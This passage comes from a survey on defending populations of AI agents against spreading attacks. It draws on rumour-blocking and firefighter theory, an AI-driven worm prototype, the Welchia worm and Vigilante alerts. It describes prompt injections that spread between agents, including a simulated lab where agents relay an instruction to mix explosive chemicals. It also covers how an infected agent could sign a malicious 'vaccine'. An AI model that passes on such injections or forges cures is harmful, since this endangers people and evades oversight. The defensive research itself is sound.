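These bounds again count people the rumour would never have reached, so they hold without any defence if the rumour would reach less than half the population. Tong and colleagues simulated up to 30 defenders, with one seed each, against an equal number of rumour sources. On a Facebook network of 4,039 people, the defenders together did about as well as one defender using the greedy algorithm, or slightly worse when each link had a 1 per cent chance of passing content on.

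This result is less surprising given that the simulated defenders choose in turn and know what the others have chosen. Their first round is effectively the greedy algorithm, with a different defender making each pick. Defenders who couldn't see each other's choices might all seed the same agent, and 30 seeds would then have no more effect than one. Publishing the list of seeded agents would avoid this, but an adaptive attacker would also learn where not to start.

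Adding a defender can help a rumour spread. Suppose one agent trusts defender B more than defender A, but the next agent trusts A more than the rumour and the rumour more than B. If only A is active, the first agent passes on A's message. It reaches the second agent at the same time as the rumour, and the second agent believes A. If B is also active, the first agent accepts B's message and passes that on instead, so the second agent believes the rumour.

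Extra defensive seeds can also speed up the rumour when agents contact neighbours one at a time and skip those that already hold some content. If a new defender seeds the neighbour that an infected agent would have contacted next, the agent skips it and may reach another neighbour before the defence does. Neither problem arises in Tong and colleagues' main model, where the rumour wins every tie and people contact neighbours even if they already hold content.

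Choosing seeds also becomes harder when several messages circulate and each agent has its own rule for breaking ties. Tong, Wang and Dong (2019) show in *On Multi-Cascade Influence Maximization* that no efficient algorithm for spreading a new message in this setting can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible reach, again under a standard assumption about computational difficulty. If warnings shared a common format and agents treated them alike whoever sent them, the problem would be closer to the simple case of one attack and one defence.

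### What a defender of AI agents needs to know

All of these methods need a map of the links between agents. A company that runs all the agents can build one from its message logs, but nobody has a complete map when agents belong to different owners. The map must also include shared files and message boards. If two teams of agents never message each other but read the same code repository, the repository is a gateway between them.

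The defender must also know where the attack started, and logs may help to trace it. In He and colleagues' results, the rules that ignored the source had almost no effect.

The chances that content crosses each link are the hardest to obtain. The social network experiments mostly assumed them, for example by setting every link to 10 per cent or by dividing one by a person's number of neighbours. A defender could test how often agents copy a known attack, but the result may not stay accurate for long. With Morris II, the rate depended heavily on how many old emails the assistant retrieved. Even perfect information doesn't help if the attack has more routes than the defender has seeds.

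### Guards for an unknown source

Before an attack, the defender can't know where it will start, so the chosen positions have to be useful against any source. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (Itkin, 2026) analyses this problem for a group of cheap, unreliable AI agents with a few stronger ones that correct them. Each agent's belief moves towards the average of its neighbours' beliefs, some agents push towards an error, and a corrector pulls the agent at its position towards the truth. Correctors help most when placed at agents whose errors spread widely or at agents that connect separate groups. Their combined benefit is submodular even if they differ in strength, so an extended greedy algorithm, which divides each corrector's added benefit by its cost, again achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible benefit. On a random network, greedy placement left less error for the same budget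 than choosing the busiest agents.

Itkin also asks whether to buy a few strong correctors or many medium ones. If extra spending on a corrector improves its quality less and less, many medium ones are better, at least when every agent is linked to every other. Tests on Qwen3 models of different sizes showed this pattern for checking facts and mathematics, but the reverse for tracing what code does. The analysis assumes that pressure from errors is steady and that correctors are already in place, so it applies to preparing for an attack rather than responding to one under way.

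A test of another defence accidentally illustrated the value of a gateway. *BlindGuard* (2025) describes a system that tries to identify compromised agents from their behaviour. In one run, the agents were linked to each other only through a central agent. An outer agent was compromised, but the system wrongly flagged the healthy central one. The attack still couldn't spread, because every route passed through the flagged agent. In a network with irregular links, similar early mistakes let wrong answers spread by other paths.

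Other defences use the links between agents to decide which ones to treat. *G-Safeguard* (2025) uses the network's structure to find attackers, then stops them from spreading malicious information. After three rounds of dialogue, it reduced attack success by an average of 18 to 20 per cent in chains and trees of agents, and by about 25 per cent in densely linked networks. *INFA-Guard* (2026) also accounts for agents that others have infected. In a system running on GPT-4o-mini, it cut the share of agents misbehaving after three rounds from 67.5 to 2.1 per cent for attacks through tools, and from 59.3 to 23.3 per cent for one set of prompt injections. Both systems oversee the whole group of agents, so neither shows how well a few seeds would work in a population that the defender doesn't control.

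A well-placed corrector can also do harm if it reacts too late and too strongly. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models correctors that respond to what an agent believed some rounds earlier. The agent may already have changed its mind by the time the correction arrives, so the correction pushes it past the truth. For errors that would otherwise fade slowly, a correction that is two rounds late must be smaller than about 62 per cent of the old error, or the agent's belief swings more and more widely around the truth. At five rounds, the limit is about 28 per cent. When language models estimated numbers under this kind of correction, errors varied more with a longer delay in five of six models. A later test with 400 factual questions couldn't establish whether delay increased or reduced the swings, largely because the models often declined to answer.

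## The firefighter problem: races that a defender cannot win

In rumour blocking, the defender plants every seed at once. A security team is more likely to protect a few agents per hour while the attack keeps spreading, and sometimes no choice of agents will stop it. Researchers can use the firefighter problem, a game Bert Hartnell introduced in 1995, to prove when such a defender must lose.

A fire breaks out at one point of a network. Each turn, the defender protects a fixed number of points that aren't burning, and then the fire spreads to every unprotected neighbour of every burning point. Burnt and protected points stay that way for the rest of the game. The fire represents an attack, and a protected point represents an agent with a patch that doesn't spread. *Fire Containment in Grids of Dimension Three and Higher* (Develin and Hartke, 2004) compares the fire to a perfectly contagious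 disease with no cure. Real attacks often fail to cross a link. A plan that stops the fire would therefore also stop a weaker attack, but a defender who loses this game might still beat a real attack.

### Fires on trees

A tree is a network whose branches never rejoin. If every point has two branches and the defender protects one point per turn, the fire burns one point at each level. The defender saves one of the source's two neighbours. The other burns and exposes two new points, and the defender can again save only one.

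With three branches per point, two of the source's three neighbours burn. Those two expose six more points, of which five burn, followed by 14 and 41 at the next two levels. The first protected point saves a third of the tree, the second a ninth, the third a twenty-seventh, and so on. These shares add up to half the tree, but the defender never stops the fire.

In general, if each burning point exposes *k* new points and the defender protects *f* per turn, a front of *b* burning points is followed by one of

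*k* × *b* − *f*.

The front stays the same size if *f* equals (*k* − 1) × *b*. If *f* is smaller, the front grows by more each turn. In a tree with two branches per point, a defender who starts five turns late faces a front of 32 burning points. If the defender protects 33 points per turn, the front shrinks to 31, 29, 25, 17 and 1, and then the fire is out. With 31 per turn, the front grows to 33, 35, 39, 47, 63 and 95.

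A defender must protect many more agents when each agent has many contacts. If each infected agent can reach nine new ones, a defender who starts at once must protect eight agents per turn to keep the attack from growing. If the defender waits three turns, that number rises to 5,832.

On an irregular tree, the defender also has to decide which branches to give up. *Toward Optimal Approximations for Resource-Minimization for Fire Containment on Trees* (2025) notes that finding the best plan is NP-hard even if no point has more than three links. But efficient algorithms can get as close to the best result as the defender likes, so computational difficulty is not what makes the defender lose here. On the regular trees above, the best plan is obvious and still fails if the defender can protect too few points.

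### One more firefighter per turn

A fire grows much more slowly on a grid than on a tree because its branches keep running into each other. Even so, *Online Firefighting on Grids* (2019) reports a proof by Wang and Moeller that protecting one point per turn can't contain a fire on an endless square grid, while protecting two can. The table combines their results with Develin and Hartke's to show the smallest number of points that burn when a fire starts at a single point.

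| Protected points per turn | Square grid | Three-dimensional grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fire never stops | Fire never stops |
| 2 | 18 | Fire never stops |
| 3 | 2 | Fire never stops |
| 4 | 1 | Fire never stops |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |

In a three-dimensional grid, every point has six neighbours. A defender who can protect five points per turn saves five of the source's neighbours, lets the sixth burn, and then protects the five new points that the sixth exposes. With only four per turn, the fire spreads for ever. Develin and Hartke prove that in any higher dimension *d*, 2*d* − 1 protected points per turn are enough to contain the fire and 2*d* − 2 are not.

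Their proof tracks the front, meaning the burning points farthest from the source. On the square grid, the points just beyond any front outnumber it by at least one. Protecting one point per turn can at most cancel that gain, so the front never shrinks. The proof also covers points protected far ahead of the fire, which don't help either.

In an intermediate case on the square grid, the number of protected points varies from turn to turn. Ng and Raff showed that any repeating pattern with an average above 1.5 per turn can stop a fire. *3/2 Firefighters are not enough* (2010) proves that this limit is exact.

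On the square grid, a defender who starts late can still eventually contain any finite fire by protecting two points per turn. Develin and Hartke prove that in three dimensions no fixed number per turn is enough to contain every finite fire, because a larger front gains more points per turn. By their formula, a defender who starts 98 turns late can't stop the fire even by protecting 100 points per turn. Had the defender started immediately, protecting five per turn would have limited the fire to two points.

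### Letting the protection spread

*Approximability of the Firefighter Problem* (Anshelevich, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2012) also studies a version in which protection spreads from point to point like the fire, as when a beneficial idea competes with a harmful one. *The Infectious Vaccination Problem* (Enright, Huggan and colleagues, 2026) studies the same game, motivated by research into vaccines that could spread among bats and protect them from rabies. In each turn, existing protection first spreads to all neighbouring points that aren't burning, then the defender protects new points, and then the fire spreads.

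On the square grid, this reverses the result for one protected point per turn. Enright and colleagues show how to contain the fire with only four seeds. If the fire starts at (0, 0), the defender plants them at (1, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −4), in that order, one per turn. The first seed keeps the fire out of its own column and everything to the right, because protection spreads up and down that column just ahead of the fire. The other seeds close off the remaining sides in the same way. The fire burns a 2-by-6 rectangle of 12 points, fewer than the 18 it burns against two ordinary protected points per turn.

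The same approach works in any number of dimensions *n*, using 2*n* seeds in total and containing the fire by turn *n*² + 1. In three dimensions, six seeds limit the fire to 120 points. If the protection did not spread, even four protected points per turn would never stop the fire.

A late defender can still contain the fire on a grid by planting the four seeds farther out. If the defender starts ten turns late, the fire on a square grid burns 572 points instead of 12. The plan depends on protection spreading as fast as the fire and winning ties. If the fire wins ties, the defender has to plant each seed one step farther away, and 32 points burn.

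On a tree, by contrast, a defender who already protects points just ahead of the fire gains nothing if the protection spreads. The fire can reach the points beyond a protected one only by going through it, so they are safe either way. Protection placed deeper in the tree can spread back towards the source and save the points in between, but the defender could have achieved the same result by directly protecting whichever of those points is nearest the source.

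A single extra link can change this. If an agent beyond the protected one also exchanges messages with an infected agent, an ordinary patch leaves that agent exposed, while a patch that spreads may reach it before the attack does. A defensive cascade therefore helps most where an attack has many routes around each seed. In a strict hierarchy, where each agent exchanges messages only with the agent above it and those below it, a few well-placed ordinary patches would work as well as a cascade.

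A good plan is also easier to compute when protection spreads. Each possible seed has a fixed set of agents that it can reach before the attack does. The number of agents saved by several seeds is the number in at least one of these sets, so it is submodular. Ordinary patches, which do not spread, may have to form a complete barrier, and then every patch except the last can appear to save almost no agents.

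Anshelevich and colleagues use this to find plans that save a guaranteed share of the best possible number on any network. Greedy choices guarantee only half, rather than the 63 per cent known from rumour blocking, because the defender has a separate limit for each turn. A more elaborate method restores the 63 per cent guarantee. *Towards more efficient infection and fire fighting* shows that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than that if links may be one-way and some agents count for more than others. Finding the best plan is NP-hard whether or not the defence spreads.

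### How large a curing budget has to be

In the firefighter problem, a point that is protected or burnt stays that way. By contrast, an agent can recover when an operator deletes an attack from its memory, but it may catch the attack again a minute later. In *When is a network epidemic hard to eliminate?*, Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2015) study how much curing capacity a defender needs when recovered nodes can be reinfected.

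In their model, an infected agent infects each healthy neighbour at a rate of one per unit of time. New infections therefore appear at a rate equal to the cut, which is the number of links between infected and healthy agents. The defender has a curing budget *r*, the average number of agents it can cure per unit of time, and may concentrate it on any infected agents. If the cut is larger than *r*, the attack gains agents faster than the defender can cure them.

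The cut changes as the defender cures agents. A network's cutwidth, *W*, is the largest cut that occurs when the defender cures a fully infected population one agent at a time, with no reinfections, in the order that keeps this maximum as small as possible. A line of agents has a cutwidth of 1, because the defender can work from one end to the other, so there is never more than one link between the healthy part and the infected part.

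A hub with 100 contacts that have no other links has a cutwidth of 50. The best order is to cure half the contacts, then the hub, then the rest, so that at most 50 links ever connect a healthy agent to an infected one. Curing the hub first would expose it to 100 infected contacts at once, and curing it last would leave 100 healthy contacts exposed to it.

*An efficient curing policy for epidemics on graphs* (2014) gives a strategy that lets the defender clear *N* agents in an expected time of at most 26*N*/*r*. This holds if the budget *r* is at least four times the cutwidth and is also large enough relative to the number of links per agent and the logarithm of the population. Drakopoulos and colleagues prove that a smaller budget can fail on networks where no agent has more than a fixed number of links and the cutwidth grows in proportion to the population. If the budget is below a certain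 fraction of the cutwidth, the expected time from some starting points, such as a fully infected population, grows exponentially with the number of agents, whatever the defender does.

Clearing the network takes so long because the defender must pass through a stage where infections outpace cures, which requires a run of luck. If infections are twice as frequent as cures throughout that stage, the chance of reducing the number of infected agents by ten is about one in a thousand, and the chance of reducing it by 100 is about one in 10³⁰. The stage is longer in larger populations, so although the attack will eventually die out, it will do so far too late to matter.

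The result depends heavily on the shape of the network. A square grid of a million agents has a cutwidth of only about 1,000. In a network of the same size where any half of the agents has many links to the other half, the cutwidth is hundreds of thousands or more, and so is the budget.

Drakopoulos and colleagues also define an outbreak's resistance, a version of the cutwidth for when only some of the agents are infected. Resistance can't exceed the number of infected agents times the largest number of links any agent has. If each agent has ten links, an outbreak of 20 agents has a resistance of at most 200, even in a population of a million. A defender who acts early therefore faces a much lower barrier.

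The quickest way to clear an outbreak can be to let it grow first. If every second agent on a line is infected, almost every link can carry a new infection, so the defender may do better to let the attack fill the line and then clear it from one end. But the model measures only the time until no agent is infected, so this would be a bad plan if infected agents can leak private data, because a leak can't be undone.

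The strategy also assumes that the defender always knows who is infected. According to *The Cost of Uncertainty in Curing Epidemics* (2017), the part of the strategy that limits damage is the part that is hard to carry out with incomplete information. Defenders normally have incomplete information when the agents belong to different companies.

These theorems apply when the curing budget is fixed and agents can be reinfected. The first condition fails if the cure spreads, because each cured agent adds curing capacity. The second fails if the cure leaves agents immune. So the theorems rule out some central clean-up operations, but not a defensive cascade.

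### When every new version restarts the race

A cure can lose its advantage if the attacker keeps changing the attack. In Hartnell's game, this would be like every protected point becoming flammable again. Cowpox had to deal with only one new version, but an attacker could keep releasing more.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the defender would have to respond. Let the attacker release a new version every *T* hours and pass it to every agent that is still infected. It grows at rate *a* until the defender releases a matching cure *h* hours later, and the number of infected agents then falls at rate *c*. The attack shrinks from one version to the next only if *ah* is less than *c*(*T* − *h*), which means

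*h* < *T* × *c*/(*a* + *c*).

Answering each version before the next one appears is therefore not always enough. If the attack doubles every hour, the cure halves it every hour once released, and a new version appears every ten hours, the defender must respond within five hours to keep the attack from growing. If the defender takes six hours, the attack doubles six times and halves only four times, so it quadruples with each version. Ten versions could take it from one agent to about a million. If the cure halved the attack twice an hour, the defender would have up to six hours and 40 minutes.

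If *h* is longer than *T*, a cure that works on only one version is always out of date. This impossibility is proved in the same sense as the firefighter results, but it applies only to version-specific cures. A defence against something every version has to do, such as copying itself into outgoing messages, would not have to restart for each new version. Nobody has proved that an adaptive attacker can always get around such a defence.

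### A worm that adapts to each target

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) showed that new attack methods may not have to come from a human attacker. The paper's prototype worm uses a freely available language model to choose a way into each computer it meets. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws behind them was enough to stop the spread. Closing one route into a computer doesn't stop a worm that can look for another. The prototype breaks into machines rather than passing instructions between agents, but it raises the same problem for a defender.

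Guan and colleagues set up an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses and released the worm in it. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to an average of 20 machines, or 62 per cent of the network. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its language model had been trained.

Some outside experts thought the alarm was overdone. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee of Trinity Washington University called the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". The machines had no active defences, and Agee said that even basic monitoring could have detected some of the worm's activity. Bob Hutchins of Lipscomb University argued that the usual precautions still work, including quick patching, strong passwords and a second login step. Tom Vazdar of the Open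 Institute of Technology disagreed, arguing that a worm that can reason will find another hole when someone closes the first.

Agee is right that the experiment can't show how the worm would do in a defended company network. The point about monitoring is weaker, because Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. Vazdar's argument is sound for a single patch, but it doesn't show that patching is useless. Every weakness an owner removes leaves the worm with fewer routes, and it dies out once its *R*₀ falls below 1, even if some routes remain open.

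The prototype was also slow. It spread from one machine to about 20 in a week, doubling every day and a half on average, while Code Red doubled every 37 minutes. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reports a rough estimate by Anthropic's researchers that a worm running on household gadgets would also take days to copy itself, but would be hard to eradicate because it has no central switch to turn off.

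Defenders may be able to write a patch within days, but getting it installed often takes longer. A patch for the flaw that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms used in 2017 had been available for months before either worm appeared. In eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, says that people still don't apply available fixes in time. Papernot adds that some weaknesses are mistakes such as reusing a password, rather than software bugs, so no software update will remove them.

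Defenders can use the same technology. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their prototype to find and repair weaknesses, and David Lie, another Toronto professor, makes a similar point in Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. One proposal is to give trusted defenders a new AI model some months before anyone can download it. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked a small group of security experts and forecasters about a four-month head start. The typical respondent expected it to reduce the risk compared with releasing the model to everyone at once, but several doubted that four months would be long enough.

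## Welchia and alerts that can be checked: the problem of trusting a cure

Models of a race between an attack and a cure usually assume that the cure works and does no damage. Welchia (also called Nachi), a worm released in August 2003, removed another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's patch against it, but it also disrupted an airline, a state government and the US Navy's network. Two years later, a system called Vigilante let computers check warnings from untrusted sources before acting on them. AI agents have no equally reliable check, so an attacker can pass off an attack as a cure.

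### The worm that installed patches

Blaster appeared on August 11, 2003. It broke into Windows computers through a flaw in remote procedure call, a service that lets one computer run functions on another. Microsoft had released a patch about a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Infections peaked on August 13. The first reports of Welchia came on August 18, so Welchia could shorten existing infections but was too late to prevent most of them.

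Welchia got in through the same flaw as Blaster, or through a second one in Microsoft's web server software, and made the computer download a copy of the worm. ITWeb reports that, according to Symantec, Welchia deleted Blaster's program file and tried to download the patch from Microsoft's update site, install it and restart the computer. It then sent pings, short messages that check whether a machine is active at a given address, to find its next targets. F-Secure found hidden text in the code that included "2004 will remove myself", and the worm did stop working once a computer's clock reached 2004.

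Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that Welchia installed the patch improperly, which could leave the computer vulnerable and interfere with installing the proper patch later. The system log still recorded the patch as installed. Microsoft also pointed to the usual advice for any compromised computer, which is to erase it and reinstall everything.

Reports of the worm's spread varied by region. IT World Canada reported that Trend Micro saw it spreading rapidly in China and South Korea, while Computer Associates had heard from only a few customers. A successor in February 2004 also removed files left by the MyDoom worm. DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* estimated that this successor increased the number of machines searching for targets by about 70,000.

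Most of the disruption came from Welchia's search for targets. Symantec described floods of pings that cut off important servers inside large companies and kept staff from cleaning up after Blaster. InternetNews' *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* notes that the worm could cripple a large company's network even if the company had already patched the flaw that Blaster used. A worm that pings more addresses per second finds targets sooner, so the traffic that clogged these networks also made the cure spread faster. The worm was programmed to stop on a set date, whether or not the outbreak had ended.

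The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it when Welchia arrived. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 PCs nearly stopped. In a mailing-list post that week, the worm researcher Nicholas Weaver (2003) passed on a report that three quarters of the network was unusable. But officials quoted in Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) said that although many users lost email and internet access, the network never fully crashed and programs on people's own PCs still worked. The Navy may have had nothing to gain from the cure, since the trade blog Smarter MSP says that Blaster had not infected its network.

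Air Canada's reservation system also failed, and passengers in Vancouver had to check in by hand, according to CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl*. In Kentucky, the worm interfered with state computers that handled vehicle registration, food stamps and child support.

### Can a worm be helpful?

The idea of a helpful worm is much older than Welchia. Its best-known advocate is Fred Cohen (not the Cohen who studied Morris II), who proposed a mathematical definition of a computer virus in 1984. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) quotes his view that there could be "useful applications of viruses". Cohen offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful one, and no one had claimed the reward when *Are There Good Viruses?* described it.

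Cohen's own example was a maintenance virus that copies itself around a network and deletes temporary files. It enters a machine only if the administrator has placed a special file there. Each copy counts how much useful work it does, and a built-in mechanism removes copies that do too little. Such a program would spread without anyone visiting each machine, and it would have two of the controls that Welchia lacked.

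In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, Bontchev sees some merit in this design but still rejects it. Anyone could create an invitation file with the right name, and the virus could not prove its identity, so an attacker could alter a copy to do harm and machines with the file would admit it. The virus was also unnecessary, because the machines could delete their own temporary files on a schedule.

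Vesselin Bontchev, then a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, asked members of an online forum why they distrusted helpful viruses and sorted their answers into a dozen objections. The first is loss of control. An author can't test a virus on every system it will reach, some of which may not exist yet, and can't recall all the copies if a bug turns up. In 1982, researchers at Xerox ran a useful program that copied itself to idle workstations. Copies left running overnight became corrupted and crashed machines throughout the network.

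Asking the owner's permission is not always safe either. Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that has to act urgently but stops to ask permission for a virus to infect the program it needs.

Attackers can also imitate a helpful virus, either by adding harmful code to a copy of it or by writing their own virus that does something useful. The Den_Zuko virus, for example, removed an older virus, Brain, and put itself in its place. So removing a known attack is poor evidence of good intentions, since an attacker may just be getting rid of a competitor.

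In an essay prompted by Welchia, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2003) treats consent as central to distributing software. He argues that good software distribution lets people choose what they want, adapts to each machine, is easy to stop or undo, and leaves a clear record of what is installed where. Each of these properties makes a worm spread less well. He writes that "A worm is not 'bad' or 'good' depending on its payload", because the method of spreading is the problem. He does recommend automatic updates for home users, though he expects that they will occasionally break a computer and that attackers will one day misuse them.

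Schneier's *Benevolent Worms* (2008) applied the same argument to Microsoft's research on updates that spread from computer to computer. Several readers objected. One compared an unpatched server to a fire that the property's owner won't let the fire brigade put out. Another argued that a helpful worm can't make things worse because it only enters machines that a harmful worm would have entered anyway.

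The fire comparison is reasonable up to a point, since an infected computer does harm other people. But the second argument does not hold for Welchia. The worm had a second way into computers, its traffic slowed machines it never entered, and it reached the Navy a few days before the patch would have.

Other readers correctly pointed out that the Microsoft paper was about efficient distribution and did not propose patching anyone without consent. This weakens Schneier's claim that spreading and good distribution are incompatible. Computers can pass signed patches to each other and still let each owner decide whether to install them, although waiting for owners to decide slows patching. Three years after Welchia, Weaver and Ellis (2006) were still arguing against proposals to fight worms with worms, in *White worms don't work*.

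Bontchev had already described a helpful virus that infects only systems whose administrators invite it. A company publishes the virus and a public key for checking that a copy is genuine. Administrators who want it post a signed invitation, and the nearest repository sends a copy, which must pass an identity check before it can install itself.

Requiring an invitation solves the problem of consent but leaves out many of the machines that most need protection. Blaster spread through computers whose owners had not installed a free patch, and those owners would have been very unlikely to invite a defensive virus. A defensive cascade that requires invitations can therefore have low coverage where the attack is strongest.

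### An alert that anyone can test

Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005) designed *Vigilante* for worms that spread too fast for people to respond, and tested it with Slammer, Blaster and Code Red. Vigilante sends out evidence of the attack, which each computer tests for itself, and never sends a cure.

Some computers act as detectors. They run a vulnerable service, such as a database server, that has no real users, so almost anything that contacts it is suspicious. The detector marks all data that arrives from the network and follows it through memory. If the service is about to run that data as code, or let it determine which code runs next, an outsider is taking control.

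The detector then writes a self-certifying alert, which names the vulnerable service, includes the messages that broke into it, and gives the position in those messages where the attacker took control. For Slammer, the position is byte 97 of a single message, and the whole alert is 457 bytes long.

A computer that receives the alert does the following:

1. It opens a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual machine that runs a copy of its own service with the same settings.
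2. It changes the attack messages at the given position, so that a successful attack will run a harmless function called Verified in place of the worm's code.
3. It sends the messages to the copy. If Verified runs, the flaw is real and this computer has it. If nothing happens within a time limit, the computer drops the alert.
4. If the test succeeds, it pauses the real service, works out which features of the messages led to the break-in, and builds a filter that blocks messages with those features.

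The test doesn't depend on who sent the alert. A false alert fails because Verified never runs, and an attacker who wants an alert to pass has to reveal a real flaw. The receiver also generates its own filter, so it never has to install a stranger's code. For Slammer, the filter checks that the first byte is 4 and that none of the bytes up to the critical position is zero. This filter blocks every variant that uses the same flaw and doesn't block any harmless messages.

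The test can also reject a valid alert, because a real attack may depend on exact timing that the sandbox doesn't reproduce. The filters for Blaster and Code Red would also miss some variants.

The table shows how long each step took, in milliseconds.

| Step | Slammer | Blaster | Code Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the alert | 18 | 206 | 2,667 |
| Test the alert | 10 | 18 | 75 |
| From attack on a detector to test by a computer four links away | 79 | 305 | 3,044 |
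| Build the filter | 24 | 273 | 3,402 |

Costa and colleagues then simulated 500,000 computers, with the worm starting in ten. When one in 1,000 vulnerable computers was a detector, each of the three worms infected fewer than 5 per cent of the vulnerable computers. Slammer had 75,000 potential victims, so this would take about 75 detectors.

Most of those infections happen before the first alert. With so few detectors, Slammer would infect about 1,000 computers, or 1.3 per cent of its potential victims, before it reached a detector. The alert then takes about 2.5 seconds to reach almost every vulnerable computer, while Slammer needed 8.5 seconds to double the number of infected computers. Vigilante worked less well in the simulations when a test took one second, when the worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer, or when 10,000 computers were infected at the start.

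Attackers who can't forge an alert that passes a computer's test can still send so many fake ones that computers have no time to test the real ones. Vigilante's computers pass on only alerts that they have tested themselves, and they limit how many they will test from each neighbour. Each computer also needs a certificate from a central authority, which stops an attacker from inventing thousands of fake members. In the simulations, infections stayed below 5 per cent even when every infected computer sent fake alerts continuously and the other computers did not limit how many they tested.

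### Testing a message to an AI agent

An agent could test a reported prompt injection in a similar way. Its program would start a copy of the agent with fake tools and a fake password, show the copy the suspicious message, and check whether it gives away the password or forwards the message. The real agent should never read the message.

The result would be less certain than Vigilante's. A software flaw usually gives the same result every time, but a language model may follow an instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. If an injection works in one run out of five, the receiver needs 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work. Each run takes at least one call to a model, so the test would probably take seconds or minutes, where Vigilante's took milliseconds. The copy also needs the agent's real memory, because Morris II's success depended on which other emails were in the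 context.

Even after a successful test, a filter is harder to build for a language model than for conventional software. Vigilante can derive the conditions for a break-in from the instructions the processor carried out. Nobody can yet extract similar conditions from a language model, and a filter that looks for particular words will miss a paraphrase.

A cure written in plain language is even harder to check. Suppose an agent receives a message asking it to delete a note about a scheduling system and forward the request to its contacts. The message is a cure if the note is a planted injection, but an attack if the note is a genuine warning. A sandbox can show that the agent would delete the note, but not whether its owner would want it deleted. A test that rejects every self-copying message would block the cure along with the worm, and some models already refuse all such text.

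The message might also contain an instruction that takes effect only next month, or only when a certain person writes. A test today would not reveal it.

### Signed vaccines

Since agents can't easily test a cure, they could check who sent it. With a digital signature, the sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and anyone can check the code with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is safe. Bontchev conceded that signing a virus would not rule out malicious code, though it would give the victim proof of where the virus came from.

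Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose that AI agents sign the defences they send each other. When an agent detects a new attack, it develops a "vaccine", tests it and sends it to other agents. Some vaccines are rules or prompts. Others change the model itself, either by shifting its internal activity in a certain direction while it runs or by adding a small set of weights. Each message contains a hash that identifies the attack (a short code computed from its pattern), a description of the defence, an expiry date and a signature tied to the sender's hardware.

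Before an agent sends out a vaccine, a component called the Thymus Simulator tests it on a set of harmless actions. The simulator rejects the vaccine if it blocks more than a fixed share of them, typically 1 to 5 per cent, or if it makes the agent's reasoning noticeably less consistent with its goal. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions a day, a vaccine that passes could still block between two and ten of them.

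This is a sensible test for a badly made vaccine, and something like it might have caught Welchia's faulty patching. But a malicious vaccine could pass by blocking the known attack without disrupting ordinary work, and still let the attacker's next message through. The risk is greatest for vaccines that change the model, because they are long lists of numbers and nobody can tell what they do by reading them.

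The order of the checks adds to the risk. In Vigilante, the receiver tests an alert before acting on it, whereas in Shen and colleagues' protocol, the receiver checks the signature, loads the vaccine, and only then finds out how well it works.

Shen and colleagues warn that even agents with good defences can end up in a compromised group if other agents "distribute malicious vaccines". The signature is meant to help, because the hardware also checks that the sender is running its proper software. But a prompt injection changes what an agent reads and remembers while leaving its software intact. An infected agent could therefore pass the hardware check and sign an attack as a vaccine with a valid key.

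The proposal also does not estimate how many malicious vaccines a population could withstand. Its epidemic equations let vaccinated agents protect susceptible ones, but have no term for a harmful vaccine. Shen and colleagues had proposed a design but not yet measured false alarms or response times in large experiments.

Signatures would be more useful if agents could not sign cures. A few security organisations could hold the signing keys and have people review each cure, and agents would only pass cures on. An infected agent could then refuse to forward a cure but could not forge one. However, the time spent on review would lengthen the attack's head start.

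Agents' programs could also limit what any cure may do. Suppose they accept only two commands, one to block messages that match a pattern and one to set a memory entry aside for the owner to inspect. A forged cure could then hide a useful note or block an innocent sender, but it could not send out private data or give the agent new instructions. The owner could undo either change. Like Bontchev's invitation, though, this protects only agents whose owners installed the program in advance.

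## Planted memories in a simulated laboratory: agents that warn their colleagues

An agent that recognises an attack can warn its colleagues in its own words, so a defensive cascade can start without defensive content from outside. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tried to encourage such warnings in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Before each attack, they planted a false memory in every agent. In one version of the memory, the agent refused a malicious request. In the other, it also alerted its colleagues. The version with the warning prevented more attacks on average, but this advantage depended on the results from one of the five models. It may also have come from each agent becoming more cautious, and not from any warnings the agents sent.

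### How an attack reaches the laboratory robot

The agents' task is to find the best conditions for making certain porous crystals. An agent called Atlas manages the project, Deng is the robot engineer, and the other five have specialist roles. Each agent handles its messages in the order they arrive. It first reasons in private notes, then writes to other agents or runs code.

After the agents have processed two messages, the attacker sends a malicious instruction to one of the five specialists, chosen at random. The instruction gives a false reason for mixing chemicals that will explode. Peigné and colleagues ruled out direct attacks on Atlas, whose authority would give the attack an advantage, and on Deng, who would probably obey at once without spreading the instruction. A run ends when an agent orders the robot to make the mixture, when the agents stop writing to each other, or when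 they reach a message limit.

In one undefended run, the infected agent Faraday wrote to Curie that all resources had to go to an urgent order from an industrial customer. Curie passed this on to Atlas, Atlas told Deng to prepare the robot, and Deng ran the code. The agents mostly reworded the attack as they passed it on, so it could spread without exact copying.

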